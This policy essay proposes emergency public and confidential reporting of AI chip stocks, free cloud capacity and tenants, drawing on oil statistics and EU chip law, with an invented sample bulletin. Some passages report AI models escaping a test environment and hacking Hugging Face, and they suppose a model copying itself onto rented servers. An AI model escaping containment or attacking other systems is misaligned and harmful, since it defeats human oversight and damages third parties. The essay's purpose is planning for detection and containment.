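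SICAS failed even though it had a trusted collector, so trust alone is not enough. Trust probably did help the EIA, which publishes its figures without approval from political officials and doesn't regulate the companies that report to it. BIS, by contrast, would be asking companies for the records that it might later use to prosecute them. A separate statistical office might get franker answers about everything except smuggling.

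The companies that report also need a regular use for the data. Intel and AMD left their sales-reporting programme when they saw no further value in it. Oil companies read the weekly report themselves, so they benefit when others report accurately. AI companies might also find a good figure for free capacity useful, but they would get nothing in return from a register that only export officials could read.

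The EU's difficulties suggest that the agency must also know who owes it a report. The EIA has a list of its respondents and can telephone a refinery that misses Monday's deadline, while the European Commission was guessing how many data centres there were. For AI chips, a list of the designers, foundries and memory makers would fit on one page. A list of everyone who owns the chips would take much longer to compile and would probably have gaps at first, as the EU's did.

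## How would public reporting run during an emergency?

The American oil survey works in a crisis because oil companies fill in the same form every week, even in normal times. An emergency system for AI chips would also have to build on regular reporting. Officials would then already have most of the figures when an emergency began, and would ask companies only about those that might have changed.

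### Which figures go out of date first?

The total amount of compute changes slowly enough that a recent count will do. If the stock grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, its weekly growth factor is the 52nd root of 2.5:

2.5^(1/52) ≈ 1.018

That is about 1.8% a week, or 7% in four weeks.

Officials could also project an old count forward. Multiplying a total from four weeks ago by 1.07 would give a figure off by only about 2% if the total was growing by a factor of 2 to 3.3 a year. If all deliveries had stopped on the day of the count, the projection would be 7% too high. With a count three months old, the projection would be 26% too high in that case, so a monthly count is worth the extra work.

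How people use the chips can change in hours. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models had escaped from one of its isolated test environments and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. The attack lasted about three days, during which the world's computing power would have grown by less than 1%. Suppliers' sales reports would have shown nothing unusual, because a model can attack another company without anyone buying or moving a chip.

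| Figure | How fast it can change | When officials need an update |
|---|---|---|
| Total stock | About 2% a week | Monthly |
| New deliveries | Over weeks | Weekly |
| Location of chips | Within days, if somebody moves them | Within a day or two of a move |
| Free capacity | Within hours | Daily |
| Who is using the chips, and for what | Within hours | On request, the same day |

Chip designers and manufacturers can provide the information for the first two rows. Only data-centre owners and cloud companies can provide the rest, and they may not know what a customer is running.

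### What has to be ready beforehand?

The agency needs a baseline count, so companies must have reported at least once before the emergency. It also needs to know whom to call. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would replace the EU's chip law and have each member state keep a standard-format list of contacts at the relevant chip companies. The EU's data-centre reporting suffered from a lack of similar basic information, because no country knew how many data centres it had.

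Lawyers should draft the compulsory order in advance. In the United States it would probably rest on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, if the Act were in force at the time.

Companies should have practised with the form too. The European Commission's proposal would let the Commission consult a sample of companies about the questions before sending a compulsory request. This consultation should improve the questions, but it would take days in an emergency, so an agency would do better to consult companies in ordinary times. It could then run an unannounced drill twice a year and measure how many companies answered correctly within 24 hours.

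Few governments seem to have practised anything similar. The European Commission ran its first simulation of a chip supply disruption with member states in 2025. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference, used public information to assess how ready 24 countries were for risks from advanced AI. It found clear gaps in emergency response and cross-border exercises, and that fewer than 30% of the countries had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

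### What could the EU switch on?

The European Chips Act of 2023 allows the Council, which represents the member states' governments, to activate a "crisis stage". The Council can do so only if serious disruptions have caused significant shortages of chips or their materials, and those shortages are seriously harming critical sectors, such as health, energy, defence and digital infrastructure, by keeping essential products from them. The European Commission can then compel chip companies to answer questions, order certain factories to serve critical sectors first, and buy chips on behalf of several governments.

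The EU had never activated the crisis stage by June 2026, when the European Commission proposed a replacement for the Act, even though supplies from the chipmaker Nexperia had been disrupted. *When Chips Run Short* (2026), a guide by the law firm Freshfields, attributes the disruption to disputes between the Dutch and Chinese authorities. The European Court of Auditors (2025) found that the crisis mechanisms were not yet ready to use. According to Lotito's *The European Chips Act* (2026), the official evaluation of the Act found that the monitoring gave only a partial view of the supply chain. The monitoring relied mainly on manufacturers and customs data, and information about distributors and the companies that use chips was fragmented.

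The 2026 proposal keeps the same crisis test but would let the European Commission compel answers earlier.

| Stage in the 2026 proposal | What starts it | Are answers compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Nothing; it runs all the time | No |
| Alert | A risk of serious disruption, or another relevant risk or event | Yes, once the Commission has consulted a board of member states |
| Crisis | Evidence that both conditions hold, then a Council vote | Yes |

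The Council could activate the crisis stage for up to 12 months at a time and renew it. When the stage expired, the emergency measures would stop immediately. As of late August, the proposal still had to go through the ordinary legislative procedure, according to Freshfields, so the details may change.

A jump in AI capabilities wouldn't meet the crisis test on its own, because the test is about shortages. Freshfields suggests that a stoppage at the company that makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips could meet it. The alert stage has a lower bar, but the European Commission could send compulsory requests only to assess the risk of a serious disruption to chip supply. A rush by companies to buy chips after alarming AI news would probably justify such requests, but a model copying itself onto rented servers probably wouldn't.

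The questions also don't suit most AI emergencies. In the crisis stage, companies would report their production capabilities, capacity and any current disruptions, but they wouldn't have to report where their chips were or who was renting them.

The proposal would also create an industry-led platform on which companies share supply data. During an alert, members could let the platform answer the European Commission's requests for them. Members would share only aggregated data that isn't commercially sensitive, so a company that wanted to keep its customers' names from officials would have a good reason to join. Only "domestic undertakings" could join, so American chip designers may not qualify. The Commission could send requests directly to any company outside the platform that sells chips in the EU.

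The fines are small for large companies. Freshfields puts the maximum for an incorrect or incomplete answer at €300,000, which is roughly what Nvidia's data-centre compute business took in every two minutes in the fiscal year to January 2025. A company that refused an order to serve critical sectors first could be fined more heavily, up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day. Based on Nvidia's data-centre compute revenue alone, that would be about $4 million a day. The EU could make its information requests much harder to ignore by using the same formula for them.

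Under one clause, an EU company that received another country's request for information about its chip business would have to give the European Commission both the questions and its answers. For example, if the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked ASML during an emergency how many lithography machines it had shipped, the Commission would get the same figures without sending its own questionnaire.

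The European Commission's proposal would not produce quick public figures in a crisis. The Commission would have to report on the crisis to the European Parliament and the board of member states at least every three months, but the proposal doesn't provide for a public bulletin.

The EU also has a broader emergency law, the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act of 2024, which has applied since May 2026. It lets the Council declare an emergency in the single market, which the Council doesn't appear to have done so far. During such an emergency, the European Commission can ask companies about their stocks and capacity for goods in short supply. But the law excludes semiconductors, so it would be of little use for counting chips. It might cover finished servers or cloud services, though nobody has tested that.

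### When should faster reporting start and stop?

The EU's crisis test is strict partly because the crisis stage allows severe measures, such as orders that override a factory's existing contracts. Answering a short form costs a company much less, so a government could reasonably demand figures on weaker evidence. Any one of three events could be enough:

- an AI developer reports a serious incident
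- government testers find a dangerous capability that officials had listed in advance
- a chip supplier warns of a major stoppage, or free capacity falls below a set level.

Developers already have deadlines for reporting incidents, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several. California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Most of these deadlines would be short enough to start a weekly bulletin, but five days is longer than the Hugging Face attack lasted. The reports go to AI regulators or state authorities, which would need a standing arrangement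 to alert the agency that counts chips.

Officials may disagree about whether an event is serious enough to declare an emergency. Mengesha and colleagues warn that such disputes can block any action, and they recommend deciding who will act, and with what authority, well before anyone crosses a threshold. A single named official could make the decision and publish the reasons the same day. A mistaken declaration would give companies a few days of paperwork.

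The list of triggers shouldn't depend on one imagined crisis. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of pandemic influenza, which was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The influenza plans didn't account for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19. A reporting form that covered only chip shortages would be similarly unhelpful if the problem were a model running on chips that a cloud company already had.

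Emergency reporting should end automatically, perhaps after 30 days, unless the official renews it and explains why. The EU's 12-month limit is too long for a system that collects the names of companies renting compute. Once the reporting ends, the agency should delete any of these names that aren't needed for an investigation.

### The first month

No government has tried this with AI chips, but a workable timetable might look like this:

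| When | What officials do | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| First 6 hours | A named official declares an emergency | The reason and the end date |
| First 24 hours | The agency projects its last count forward and asks cloud companies about unusual use | The last regular total |
| Day 3 | Companies return a short form on sites, tenants and free capacity | The first bulletin |
| Every day after that | Cloud companies report free capacity and sudden changes in use | Nothing new |
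| Every week | Suppliers report deliveries by Monday evening | A bulletin on Wednesday |
| Day 30 | The official ends or renews the reporting | The decision and the reasons |
| Within six months | The agency reviews its mistakes | The review and the delayed figures |

The first day's calls needn't take long, because five companies own most of the world's AI compute. Reaching the smaller owners would take much more work.

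In the United States, BIS would probably have to send the compulsory order, because it holds the delegated power. A statistical office could then process the answers and publish the bulletin without asking political officials for approval, as the EIA does for oil. Investigators would receive the names of sites and tenants separately.

### What would a bulletin look like?

Every figure in this example is invented. Members of the public would see only the lines marked "Public".

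**AI compute bulletin no. 2, Wednesday 14 April 2027 (INVENTED EXAMPLE)**

*Emergency reporting began on 5 April and will end on 5 May unless renewed. We have found no interruption to chip deliveries.*

| Line | Invented figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, including estimates for Chinese suppliers | 60 to 70 million H100-equivalents | Public |
| US stock | 45 to 50 million H100-equivalents | Public |
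| Date of the last full count | 26 March, projected forward | Public |
| Share of rentable US capacity that is free | 5% to 10% (last week 10% to 15%) | Public |
| Typical wait for 64 GPUs | 19 days (last week 12) | Public |
| One-year H100 contract | $2.60 an hour (last week $2.45) | Public |
| Official requests for tenants' names | 14 sent, 13 answered | Public |
| Chips delivered last week | 1.2 million H100-equivalents | Delayed until suppliers publish quarterly results |
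| Free capacity in each region | Virginia 2%, Texas 11% | Delayed three months |
| Companies that missed the deadline | One cloud company | Delayed until the emergency ends |
| Chips not yet confirmed at their registered site | 41,000 at three sites | Confidential |
| Sudden changes in use | One tenant went from 2,000 chips to 30,000 in 48 hours | Confidential |
| Tenants with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents | 37 names, with sites | Confidential |

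The public report gives the stock of AI chips in wide ranges because readers don't need more precision, and the stock will rarely move from one range to the next in a single week. Weekly delivery figures are more sensitive because Nvidia accounts for most deliveries and investors could trade on an early figure.

The line about 14 requests is there to show how often officials are using their power to ask who is renting compute, without revealing whom they asked about.

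The most important line for officials may well be the one showing that a tenant went from 2,000 chips to 30,000. The increase may have an innocent explanation, such as a planned training run, but someone would need to call the cloud company that afternoon. Public totals would not reveal the increase, because they would already include those chips.

### What do writers on AI emergencies ask for?

Most proposals for AI emergencies are about what governments should know. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) argues that technical expertise is concentrated in a handful of companies and that the US government is trying to catch up. It recommends that developers tell the government more, and that the White House science office plan for compulsory information sharing and testing in case voluntary arrangements prove inadequate. It also recommends contingency plans for particular scenarios, regular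 exercises with companies, a review after each incident, and regular reports to Congress by a group of national security officials. The plan would give the government information mainly about AI developers rather than chip suppliers, and it does not recommend public reporting.

Mengesha and colleagues also made pilot ratings of what governments must be able to do. Getting institutions to act and working with other countries were useful in the widest range of scenarios. When they counted only actions that could decide the outcome, containing an AI system already in use came first. Preparing for the very worst scenarios added a few more capabilities, all for containing compute, models, deployed systems or infrastructure. The ratings are tentative, but officials can't contain compute unless they know where it is and who controls it. This is a stronger reason for including the bulletin's confidential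 lines than its public ones.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments would have to track both existing chips and new production to keep the option of halting or slowing AI development. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers new production much easier to track because a few factories make nearly all advanced chips. Chips that have already spread may be impossible to recover, and smuggled ones may have left no records, which is a strong reason to start counting before an emergency. The information would go to governments, including rivals that wanted to verify each other's compliance, and the argument doesn't depend on making it public.

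Barnett also explains why a chip count becomes less useful once a dangerous model exists. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train a leading model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. A register of owners with 1,000 H100-equivalents or more would probably include the cluster that trained the model but could easily miss a server running a stolen copy.

In a letter to congressional leaders on 26 May 2026, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked for a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and staff under government control. Lehane compares this to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency oil stock, and points out that AI models improve within months while new compute takes much longer to install, so a government that waits for an emergency will be too late. Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, could run OpenAI's o3 model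 securely because it already had a suitable supercomputer.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in this, since it sells models that the government could run on the reserve, and the letter promotes its cybersecurity products. The argument about delay is still sound. But the letter doesn't ask for reporting on chip supply, which the comparison with oil suggests the government would need. Without something like the weekly oil figures, officials would have trouble judging when to use an AI reserve, or how much a large government purchase would worsen a shortage for everyone else.

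### Should the public see any of it?

Public figures would matter most if the government began deciding who got chips. Under the EU's proposal, an order for a critical sector would take priority over a factory's other contracts, and the factory wouldn't be liable for the resulting delays. A carmaker whose chips went to a hospital supplier instead could at least use published figures to check whether the shortage was real.

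Publication would also help people catch officials who exaggerated. If a minister claimed that compute had run out while the bulletin showed 30% of capacity free, journalists would question the claim. Outsiders could compare the reported stock with Epoch AI's estimates and the reported price with private indices, which would make either figure hard to invent. Suppliers would face the same scrutiny if they blamed a shortage for a sudden price rise.

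Publishing a low figure for free capacity could, however, set off hoarding, and publishing details of sites could help an attacker. Early figures are also likely to contain mistakes. Suppose a large cloud company leaves one region out of its first report, so the agency reports in its bulletin that 4% of capacity is free when the true figure is 12%. Buyers may reserve all the free capacity before the agency can publish a correction. The agency should therefore check unusual answers by telephone before the first bulletin, even if that delays the bulletin by a day.

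A bulletin that shows normal supply could also falsely reassure people. Stock, deliveries and prices might all be steady while a dangerous model ran on a few servers, so the bulletin should state that it measures the supply of compute and can't show whether an AI system is under control. It should also leave out how officials search for unusual use. If it revealed that they checked only tenants with more than 1,000 chips, for example, a tenant could avoid the check by renting 900.

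The public lines in the example seem worth publishing, because they name no one and give buyers little information they can't already get from prices and waiting times. The line on free capacity is the hardest to decide on. If the agency published it in quiet weeks and dropped it in alarming ones, readers would soon treat its absence as a warning. The agency would therefore have to decide before any emergency whether to publish that line every week or never.
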